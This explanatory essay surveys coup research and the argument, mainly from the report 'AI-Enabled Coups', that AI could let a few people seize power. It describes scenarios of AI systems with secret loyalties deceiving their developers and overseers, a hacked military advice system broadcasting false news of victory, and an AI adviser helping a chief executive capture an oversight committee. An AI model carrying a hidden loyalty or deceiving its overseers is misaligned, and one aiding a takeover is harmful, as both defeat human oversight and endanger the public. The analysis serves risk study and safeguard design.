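# Could AI make coups and authoritarian takeovers easier? The argument and the political science of coups

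## What a coup is and what it takes

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coups in their heyday transferred power about as often as elections did. They became rarer after the Cold War, but since 2020 soldiers have again taken power in several African states. Some AI researchers now argue that artificial intelligence will let fewer and less skilled people seize a state, because it could supply expertise, coordinate plotters and do the work of the soldiers and officials whose help a takeover now requires. Whether they are right depends partly on what decides whether a coup succeeds. Political scientists disagree about this, with some stressing what soldiers expect one another to do, others the balance of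 force and loyalty, and others the ruler's defences.

### Coups, self-coups and consolidation

The definition above follows Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the article that presents the list of coups most quantitative research uses. The target has to be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor food rations was a mutiny, not a coup. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, which excludes rebels, crowds and foreign armies, though civilian ministers qualify. The act has to be illegal and visible, but nobody has to die. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

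Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of 1991 therefore failed, because its leaders removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but prefer it to a test based on what the plotters wanted, since coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom.

In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader already in office illegally removes the checks on his or her power, as President Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Authoritarian consolidation is slower. A ruler weakens the courts, legislature, press and rivals until none can constrain him or her, and may never commit a flagrantly illegal act. Powell and Thyne count neither as a coup, and they left out of their list 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders that earlier scholars had recorded as coups. That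 choice makes sense for studying how rulers fall, but it means that if AI mainly helped incumbents escape their constraints, the standard list of coups would show no change.

### One event, several counts

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Scholars still disagree about whether this was an attempted coup. *Forum* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022), a set of short essays on the question, includes thirteen definitions of a coup, dating from 1639 to 2019. In the opening essay, Powell and Ben Hammou point out that the modern definitions fit the event badly because the crowd wanted to keep the incumbent in power. They suggest that "self-coup" might fit better. In the same collection, Drew Kinney calls the storming a coup attempt led by civilians.

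The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, keeps a broader registry. It requires an initiator, a target with real control over national policy, a credible threat to that target's power, illegal or irregular means, and organisation. The target may be a legislature, and the perpetrators may hold no office. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) recounts that its researchers at first withheld judgment on the January 2021 assault on the US Capitol, because they could not tell whether anyone had organised it in advance or meant to do more than disrupt the session. Within three weeks, court documents and first-hand accounts had convinced them of both. They now classify the assault as both an attempted self-coup by the president and an attempted "dissident coup" by groups in the crowd, although it does not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's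 definition.

If a small group with no position in the state took power with the help of AI, the Cline Center would include the takeover in its registry, but Powell and Thyne would have to leave it out.

### The record since 1950

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from fourteen earlier datasets and rejected more than 800 of them. They found no trace of some in news archives, and others turned out to be plots, insurgent attacks or protests. Their final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) presented a second dataset, Colpus, in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* to record who carries out coups and for what purpose. John Chin reported its totals in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region* (2025). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page has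 the current figures for the broadest list.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts, including successes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Colpus, from allAfrica | 1946–October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. Its registry grew from 975 events in the 2022 version to 1,161 in the latest, and the number of successful coups in it rose by 31. Since the world did not see 31 successful coups in those years, most of the growth must be older events that the researchers found or reclassified. Anyone looking for an effect of AI in such a series would first have to remove that growth.

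No dataset shows a steady trend in coups from decade to decade. In Powell and Thyne's data, attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in 1963 and twelve more in 1966. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. The success rate followed a different pattern. It was high around 1970 and again around 1980, fell until the turn of the century, and then recovered, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. According to the Institute for Advanced Study article, there were about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half succeeded.

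Coup attempts became less frequent after 2010. VOA's *By The Numbers*, drawing on Powell and Thyne's updated list, gives 492 attempts up to October 2023. Subtracting the original 457 leaves about 35 in nearly thirteen years, or fewer than three a year, compared with an average of seven and a half before. This estimate is rough because Powell and Thyne also revise old entries. Noon Post reports from the same data that successful coups had fallen to about one a year in the decade before 2021. There were five in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar.

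Africa accounts for most of the rise. The Conversation's *Coup contagion?* (2025) counts 11 successful and 5 failed coups there from 2020 to mid-December 2025, a success rate of 69 per cent and a pace of nearly three attempts a year. That is faster than the roughly two a year of the previous two decades, but slower than the average of about four a year that TRT World's *1950 to 2023* gives for 1960 to 2000. Chin attributes the recent wave to terrorist violence, falling trust in institutions and leaders, and weaker international penalties. His explanation does not include AI, and the spread of chatbots in the same years is not a reason to add it.

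Officers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau in November, and an attempt in Benin collapsed within a day in December. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government across the capital, Niamey, and lost, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne provisionally added the Niger attempt to their data that day and warned that substantial revisions would follow, so any total for 2026 is tentative. The authorities in Burkina Faso announced in January 2026 that they had uncovered a plot, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). If an alleged plot like this belongs in any coup dataset, it belongs in the Cline Center's, as a conspiracy.

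Coups cluster in poor and unstable states. Of the 457 attempts up to 2010, Africa had 169, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Even in the affected regions, coups are unusual. *Coups and regimes*, an online text that uses Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or about 4 per cent. A few countries account for many of the attempts. Bolivia has had 23 and Argentina 20, and Venezuela has had 13 without success.

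More than 90 per cent of coups have happened under undemocratic governments, according to the London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by master's students. The most exposed regimes in its data are hybrids, which hold elections but rig them. When KTVZ reported on the Cline Center's broad registry of coups in 2021, the only entries for the United States were the Capitol attack and a 1948 conspiracy by members of the Communist Party. Rich democracies evidently have strong protection against coups, but there are too few cases to estimate which parts of that protection matter most, or how much of it would survive if a takeover needed fewer people. The project's statistical model, built on conditions such as military influence and regime type, failed to predict the Capitol attack.

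### What a takeover needs

A coup needs the help, or at least the consent, of people with weapons. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed to take power because he could not win support throughout the military. But the plotters' own firepower seldom decides the outcome. Chin writes that in a typical attempt, much of the army stays neutral until it can see who will win. In the Colpus data, 85 per cent of coup attempts succeed when nobody threatens force, usually because the security forces have stayed united under their commanders. Fewer than 40 per cent succeed when the fighting kills more than a thousand people. These figures do not show that violence causes coups to fail, since plotters who meet no resistance have no reason to use it.

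Know-how is harder to observe. Plotters have to understand how their state is commanded and then run it themselves. Coups by government insiders and senior officers in the capital succeed most often, which fits the idea that such knowledge matters, although these people also have rank, troops and friends. Experience may matter too. The students at the London School of Economics found that a coup in the previous five years was associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk, and they suggest that later plotters learn from past coups that a takeover is possible.

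A coup depends on the cooperation of many people, but each additional person might give away the secret. Past a certain point, the plotters also need the cooperation of soldiers they never recruited, who are watching one another. Common knowledge is what matters at that point. If a host tells ten guests separately that dinner is at eight, each of them knows the time but not whether the others do. If she announces it to the whole room, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. One school of political scientists uses this difference to explain coups. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose.

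Finally, other people have to accept the result. In Benin, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage, according to Chin in Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup*. Nigeria then sent fighter jets and the West African regional bloc sent troops, so anyone still waiting to choose a side could see which would win. Acceptance also matters after the first week. US law bars direct aid to governments that came to power through a military coup, although it allows a waiver on national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). Rulers try to deny plotters all of these needs at once through coup-proofing, which includes purges, loyalist appointments and rival security forces.

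The argument is that AI would make most of these requirements easier to meet. A capable model could give know-how to people who lack it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, could take over planning and staff work. Armed machines and automated offices might one day replace soldiers and civil servants who would refuse an illegal order. Secrecy would also improve, because fewer people would know about the plot and be able to betray it. The argument is weakest for acceptance. AI can produce and spread false information in the first hours of a crisis, but a neighbouring state with a capable military has its own ways of finding out who controls the presidential palace.

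### Lowering the barrier

People who warn about AI and coups often speak of lowering the barrier. The phrase covers several different changes, and a simple product separates them:

*successful coups per year = groups able to try × chance that each tries in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

To use invented numbers, if 100 groups in the world could attempt a coup, each had a 5 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and half of all attempts succeeded, there would be an average of 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 successful coups a year.

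AI could change each factor separately. If expert advice doubled the number of able groups to 200, the total would rise to 5. If better secrecy made groups bolder and raised the chance that each one tries from 5 to 8 per cent, the total would be 4. If better execution raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the total would be 3. All three changes together give 200 × 0.08 × 0.6 = 9.6, almost four times the starting figure, though no factor more than doubled. The same arithmetic applies to defence. If a ruler's surveillance halved the chance that each group tries, the total would fall from 2.5 to 1.25.

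The factors also affect one another. Suppose AI adds 100 new groups that are as willing as the old ones but less competent, so that only 10 per cent of their attempts succeed. Attempts double from 5 to 10 a year and successes rise from 2.5 to 3, but the overall success rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Better defences can raise the success rate of the attempts that still take place, because they discourage the weakest plots first. The long-run success rate, which has stayed near one half while attempts became much rarer, is therefore poor evidence of how difficult coups are, and any statistical test on coup counts has to allow for these effects.

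Self-coups differ from other coups because each state has only one incumbent, so AI cannot increase the number of groups able to attempt one. It can change only how tempted incumbents are to try and how often they succeed. Incumbents also start with an advantage, since they already command an army, a treasury and a civil service.

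## The case that AI would let a few people seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published their report in April 2025. They think such a takeover could happen in established democracies as well as dictatorships. Their definition of "coups" includes military coups, self-coups by heads of state and takeovers by the leaders of AI companies, so their claim covers more kinds of event than Powell and Thyne's list.

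### Why rulers need people

The argument begins with the fact that nobody rules alone. Soldiers provide a ruler's force, civil servants carry out orders, and a large workforce produces the wealth that pays for both. These people can refuse, resign or talk to the press, which limits both rulers and plotters. One of the report's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Richard Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him. Refusal is evidently a much stronger check when a ruler needs thousands of willing people than when he needs only one.

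Davidson and colleagues then argue that advanced AI could do the work of all these people, and they support this with a rough calculation. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of it. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American worker works about 1,800, so the copies would be equivalent to a workforce of between 5 million and 50 billion people. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

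At the low end of that range, one company would have a quarter as many workers as the world has researchers. Davidson and colleagues favour the high end, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient once it helps with its own development. The calculation covers only mental work. For physical work, they cite the writer Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. They accept that significant technical progress is needed before robots can match people at every physical task.

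If machines can do the work, a ruler no longer has to win over the people who used to do it, and those people lose their power to refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a later essay on the same problem, describes AI in economic terms as capital that substitutes for labour, and notes that far fewer people own capital than can offer labour.

But this last step requires an institution to replace people with capable machines that obey one person rather than the law. A robot soldier that refused illegal orders would obstruct a plotter as much as a human who refused them, and perhaps more, since nobody could bribe it with a promotion or threaten its family. Davidson and colleagues agree that AI systems will not obey leaders slavishly by default, but they spend much of their report explaining how such obedience might still come about.

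They mean AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025 they judged that existing systems were too limited to help a plotter significantly, but thought the stronger kind might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Most of their scenarios also require armies or governments to have adopted such systems widely, and some people to have much better AI than others. They write that if everyone had equally good AI, different groups could still keep one another in check.

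They do not assume that only one company leads the field, although they think the danger would be much greater if it did. They also do not assume that anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If developers solve it, someone can make a system loyal to himself. If they fail without noticing, a plotter may win a coup using AI systems that only seem loyal, and then lose power to them.

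### Whom the machines would obey

The report names three risk factors. The most straightforward is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above the law and institutions. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state is the army's legal commander, so he can justify insisting that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots follow some of his illegal orders.

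In this scenario, the army could buy robots loyal to the leader without anyone planning a coup. The leader wants reliable subordinates, the generals are in a hurry, and it is hard to specify how the robots should behave. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal, and a robot that has to choose between them may have little information beyond what its commanders supply. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson told the host, Daniel Filan, that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president. He thought this would go against the intention of the Constitution, but was not confident that its text would forbid it.

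An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but actually serves someone else, much as a spy does. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at an AI company. Companies increasingly use their existing AI to build the next generation, so a secret loyalty in one generation might pass to its successors and eventually to systems that an army buys.

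The report described the deception that developers could then train into AI as basic and easy to discover, and said it was unclear whether hiding a loyalty or detecting one would become easier. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Detection may therefore depend heavily on how much access a company gives its inspectors.

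Davidson was more doubtful about this route when he spoke to AXRP. A company that created a secret loyalty could not rule out that a new test would expose it years later. Armies would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different equipment, rather than one general system, and contractors and security staff would inspect the designs. He thought that keeping hidden control over so many different systems might be impossible.

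### Unequal access

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much stronger than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer leading AI developers in future because, by their figures, the cost of developing the best models rises about 2.5-fold each year, and because governments might merge projects for security. They concede that there is some evidence against this. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Competitors can therefore often copy a leading model's abilities within a year or two.

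Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. The forecast describes something nobody has observed, and the argument for exclusive access is considerably weaker without it.

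Access could also narrow inside a company. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and some internal versions lack the restrictions placed on the public ones. Many researchers now need those internal versions for their work. If AI replaced the researchers, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues might be the only people with access, and outsiders might not know how capable the systems were. A head of state could demand similar access on grounds of national security.

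The three risk factors can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him could tell them to make later systems secretly loyal, without involving a human engineer who might object. A head of state with the best AI adviser could use it to win the political argument for obedient military systems. A secretly loyal system could widen its owner's lead by doing worse work for everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor had a 10 per cent chance of arising. If they were independent, the probability of all three arising together would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If exclusive access raised the chance of each of the others to 50 per cent, it would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, 25 times as high. These numbers are invented, and the report does not estimate the real ones.

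In the scenario that combines all three, the US government merges AI development into a single project in 2030 and gives its director broad authority. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that only he can use then suggests making every later system secretly loyal to him, and no outside body has AI good enough to detect this. The military adopts the systems. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. For this to work, the government must leave one man unsupervised, outside bodies must miss the secret loyalties, and the military must depend on a single source for its AI. To address these conditions, the report mainly recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, that outside auditors check for hidden loyalties, and that no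 individual control enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Replacing accomplices or assisting them

The report makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger claim is that AI could replace accomplices, so a plotter would need few or no other people. The weaker claim is that AI could help people who still need supporters carry out a conventional coup or a self-coup, by assisting with strategy, propaganda, legal pretexts and control of information. The table groups the report's paths to power by these two claims.

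| Path | What has to exist first | Who might use it | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Autonomous forces that put one person's orders first | Head of state or senior officer | Replaces soldiers |
| Secret loyalty | Autonomous forces built with compromised AI | AI company leader | Replaces soldiers |
| Hacking | Autonomous forces, and a large lead in hacking ability | Anyone with exclusive access | Replaces some forces and disables others |
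| Secret military build-up | Automated research and manufacturing | AI company leader, head of state or senior officer | Replaces soldiers and weapons workers |
| Conventional coup | Plotters with an advantage in AI | Senior officers | Assists human plotters |
| Self-coup | AI in government offices, or exclusive access to strong AI | Head of state | Assists the ruler and replaces some officials |

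The stronger claim would be a sharper break with the past, because a person with no following in the army has hardly ever been able to attempt a coup. If machines replaced soldiers, more groups could try. But this would also require far more technology. The first three paths in the table require an army that has adopted fully autonomous weapons on a large scale, and the fourth requires factories that could produce an arsenal without human workers who might report it.

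Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter would not need a fully automated army. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough for 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Small forces have won because the rest of the army did nothing, and human soldiers hold back for reasons that include fear of bloodshed and uncertainty about who is winning. Unless automation were nearly complete, a plotter with loyal robots would still have to worry about what the remaining soldiers believed.

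The weaker claim requires less. A government rarely has enough staff to use all its legal powers, so cheap AI labour could let a ruler watch more people and prosecute opponents selectively. The ruler could also use AI to find loopholes in the constitution, tailor political messages and choose which allies to court. AI might also make countries less stable through job losses and new political conflicts. And if governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies, they might have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. Political scientists call a similar effect in oil-rich states the resource curse.

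In the report's example of a self-coup, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and reserves its strongest systems for himself. The systems help his party win elections by landslides, and he uses them to watch the population and take opponents to court. He then carries out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign state, and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can resist effectively. Rulers have used most of these methods before. AI would make them easier to use and perhaps more effective, but the ruler's advantage would depend on denying his opponents equally good AI.

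### An adviser that announces victory

The report's example of a conventional military coup also belongs to the weaker claim. In it, an army's personnel rely on AI for strategic advice, though its forces are not fully automated. Several companies sell such systems, but most personnel use the same one because it is the best. During a confrontation with a foreign power, some senior officers decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. A few of them have access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, which the group uses to take over the advice system. They then use the system to tell everyone in the military, at the same time, that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers occupy the main government buildings without serious resistance from the army.

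A false message might have this effect because an officer who supports the government may help defend it only if he expects others to do the same. He does not want to stand alone or fire on his own army. Before the message, he assumes that his colleagues would resist a coup. Afterwards, he assumes that they have accepted it, so he accepts it too. If enough officers reason this way, the message becomes true, even if it changes no one's political opinions and brings no more soldiers into the plot.

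Davidson and colleagues take this reasoning from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that the coup is bound to succeed. Davidson told AXRP that he found Singh's argument fairly compelling, and gave Singh's example of plotters who capture a radio station and broadcast a believable announcement of victory. In the AI scenario, the advice system serves the same purpose as the broadcast.

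Advice from a shared AI system is not quite equivalent to a national broadcast. A broadcast helps to create common knowledge, but an officer reading advice on his own screen can infer that his colleagues have received the same advice only if he knows that they use the same system. Knowing this also gives him a reason to be suspicious, because a single compromised system would give them all the same advice. He could check by telephoning another unit or looking for tanks in the street. The scenario works best if officers trust the system more than they trust one another, and if the plotters act before people compare what they have been told. It loses much of its force if Singh is wrong about what decides coups.

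### The easiest route

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, leaders of AI companies and military officials. They don't say how many of these people would want to. They find it most plausible that someone would start by seeking moderate power and go further when an opportunity appeared.

In his interview with AXRP, Davidson compared heads of state with company leaders and saw advantages on each side. A company leader has exclusive access to the company's best AI almost by default, while a head of state would have to intervene in its development to get that access. But the company leader would have to keep any disloyalty in the systems secret. A head of state could argue openly that military AI ought to obey the commander-in-chief, so there would be no hidden plot to discover. Davidson thought the risk of a self-coup was especially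 high in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face few constraints.

The head of state arguably has the easiest route to seizing power. He already commands the security forces, and officials expect him to make fast decisions in an emergency, while courts and legislatures may need months to respond. He can succeed without his subordinates' active support if they decide, at each legally ambiguous step, that resistance is too risky. A company that tried to raise its own army would have to hide it from a government that already had one, so its leader would probably do better to gain influence over the state than to fight it.

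The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a conversation published by Executive Functions that AI available in the near term could greatly increase a president's control over the executive branch. He reasoned that officials run the branch largely by writing memos and sending emails, and AI companies are trying to automate that kind of work. This would require neither robot soldiers nor AI better than every human expert. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, also expect AI to replace federal workers sooner or later. A president who replaced reluctant officials with obedient software would remove one check on his power, even if the army remained entirely human.

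Alex Kastner's 2025 fictional scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, also has a company leader end up working through the state. The chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside, so he secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself. The government sets up an oversight committee, but the AI that advises its members is already loyal to him. The AI also helps persuade the government to shut down rival projects, and quietly improves his public image. After a political ally wins the presidency in 2028, he becomes a special adviser and gradually takes over the real decisions, so he no longer needs a military coup, though he could probably stage one.

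The scenario assumes that developers have solved alignment but still cannot reliably check an AI system's goals. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive wants power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between the first two assumptions, since developers who cannot check a system's goals will struggle to know whether they have set them correctly. Members of its team put the chance that a company leader uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that AI itself does not take over first. These are personal guesses, and their tenfold range reflects how little evidence there is to base them on.

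Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, made a shorter version of the argument in an interview that aired in September 2026. As Burg and Jekielek reported in The Epoch Times, he said that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, could in effect control the country. He wanted the leading companies to slow down, but warned that nationalising them would shift the same power to the presidency.

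Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, has since put more emphasis on ways power could become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a future in which the United States still holds elections, but political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, most people live on payments from the state, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She thought public opinion and deals between powerful organisations would matter more in such a future than robot armies. She also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

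### Objections and replies

Established democracies almost never have military coups, which seems to count heavily against the argument. Davidson accepts this record, and in his interview with AXRP he described American soldiers as strongly loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. But he argued that machines would not have this loyalty unless someone designed it into them, so the record is weak evidence about an automated army. He added that democracies have resisted self-coups less well than military coups, citing Venezuela and Hungary. His point about machine loyalty supports only the stronger claim, in which AI replaces soldiers, because AI that merely assisted plotters would leave the loyal soldiers in place.

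Filan asked why other people could not use their own AI to stop a plot. Davidson answered that a plotter with exclusive access has better AI than his opponents, while a head of state with singularly loyal systems controls equipment and legal powers that the opponents lack. A private citizen's AI might give excellent advice about resisting a robot army, but the citizen could not install it in the robots. This is a good answer where the state has already automated its forces or offices. Davidson granted that where people still do the work, they could use AI of their own choosing.

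A plotter might also hesitate to trust his AI systems. Filan argued that a company able to build a system that hid its loyalty from everyone else should worry that the system was deceiving the company too. Davidson replied that a system able to deceive the company would not necessarily want to, and that the company might have private tests it had not taught the system to pass. He conceded that a coup would probably require the company to spread its AI faster than it otherwise would, and that a company worried about losing control might therefore hold back. The AI Futures Project takes Filan's argument further, saying that a plotter would need unreasonable confidence to proceed, because an AI system that serves him looks the same from the outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him.

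In a forum discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter argued that slightly biased media and slight sabotage of rivals would hardly make anyone a dictator. After others pointed out that the AI in the story was vastly better than humans at politics, the commenter found the plot more plausible, but still doubted that weaker systems could achieve the same result. The disagreement is about how much political skill can achieve against alert opponents who have their own supporters, and a fictional scenario cannot settle that.

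Qureshi objected more broadly that almost everyone, including most of today's elite, would lose if a tiny group took control, so they ought to unite against it. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast for institutions designed to work at human speed, and that people might not recognise what was happening or might be distracted by wars and unemployment. Some of the elite might also grow so rich from AI that they stopped objecting. She did not think the situation was hopeless, because AI could also help large numbers of people coordinate to defend their interests.

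A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot change its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that rival officials and companies would have reason to defend arrangements that protect them. They also expect many would-be plotters to be opportunists, whom even removable safeguards might deter. Hadshar told Qureshi that some safeguards could shift power from one potential usurper to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but gives officials more control over AI. Audits for secret loyalties could prevent a well-meaning company from disabling systems that a government was abusing. She said that even a tool that helps citizens coordinate could help people plan a coup.

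## The view that coups succeed by coordinating soldiers' expectations

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh argues that officers choose sides in a coup largely by guessing what other officers will do. A false announcement of victory can win a coup only if officers do choose this way. Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact", which means making success look so certain that officers who want to be on the winning side join the plotters or stand aside, whether or not they wanted the coup.

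Naunihal Singh described how officers reason during a coup in a 2022 episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*. An officer wonders which side will win, what his colleagues think, and whether resistance could start a civil war. The Spanish Civil War began as a coup that neither side could finish, and Singh said that this possibility haunts officers. Some later explain that they preferred one side but backed the other because it was starting to win, and they thought stability mattered more than their own politics.

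An officer therefore has to judge what other officers think. Singh took much of this reasoning from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to a 2015 review on the political science site Good Authority.

### Battles, elections and expectations

Singh sets his theory against two others. In the first, a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this view mainly with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, which stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh objects that the two sides in a coup, unlike countries at war, both hope to govern the same state afterwards, so they are reluctant to wreck it. When events turn against them, they usually surrender or flee.

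In the second theory, a coup is like an election in which only people with power vote, and each officer backs the side he agrees with. Orbach recalls a historian describing the 20 July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler as Nazi Germany's last ballot, held among the generals. Singh rejects this view too. He interviewed Ghanaian officers who had been on both sides of several coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

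Civilian opinion can also mislead. The reviewer for Good Authority had once called another coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. Singh replied with the example of Mali, and the reviewer conceded that earlier surveys were a poor guide to whether people would support a coup once it happened.

The three theories often predict the same winner, since soldiers usually expect the stronger or more popular side to win. They differ when a weak or unpopular side manages to look certain of victory, and that case matters most for the argument about AI. To make coups easier, AI would have to give plotters more force if coups are battles, or change officers' political opinions if they are elections. If Singh is right, AI may only need to change, for a few hours, what officers believe about one another.

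### A game with two commanders

A small example shows how expectations could decide the outcome. Suppose an army commander has to choose between joining a coup and staying loyal to the government. The invented numbers below stand for how good or bad each result would be for him.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 4 | −6 |
| He stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

A soldier fares worst if he joins a coup that fails, since he might go to prison or be shot. If he stays loyal to a government that falls, he loses much less, perhaps only a promotion.

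Assume first that he leads one regiment among many, so his own choice hardly affects the outcome. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. His average payoffs are:

*joining: 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6*

*staying loyal: −1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −p*

He does better by joining than by staying loyal if 10*p* − 6 is greater than −*p*, so he joins if *p* is greater than 6/11, or about 55 per cent.

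In this example, political opinions only change how likely success must be before a commander joins. One who dislikes the plotters might value joining a successful coup at 1 instead of 4. He would then join only if he thought the chance of success was above 75 per cent. If news from the capital raised his estimate from 30 to 90 per cent, and did the same for a commander who favoured the plotters, both would change sides.

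Now suppose there are only two commanders, and the coup fails if either refuses to join. A commander who stays loyal is then certain to get 0, so joining is worthwhile only if 10*q* − 6 is greater than 0, where *q* is the chance that the other commander joins. The threshold rises slightly, to 60 per cent, because he can now be sure of avoiding the losing side by refusing.

The plotters send each commander a private message asking him to join. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and neither commander can find out whether the other has received his. A commander who gets the message knows that the other has at most a 50 per cent chance of joining. His average payoff from joining is at best 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so he refuses. The other commander reasons the same way, so the coup fails even if both messages arrive and both men wanted it to succeed.

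A broadcast can solve this problem. If each commander hears it and knows the other has heard it, each can expect the other to act on it. Joining then brings 4, and refusing brings 0. But the broadcast does not guarantee success. If each commander thinks the other has heard the announcement and dismissed it, joining brings −6 and both do better by refusing. Joining together and refusing together are both equilibria, meaning that neither commander would gain by changing his choice alone. This is why Singh cares what plotters say on the radio as well as whether they control it. According to Orbach, Singh thinks speeches about the justice of the cause waste the opportunity, because listeners need to hear that the matter is already settled.

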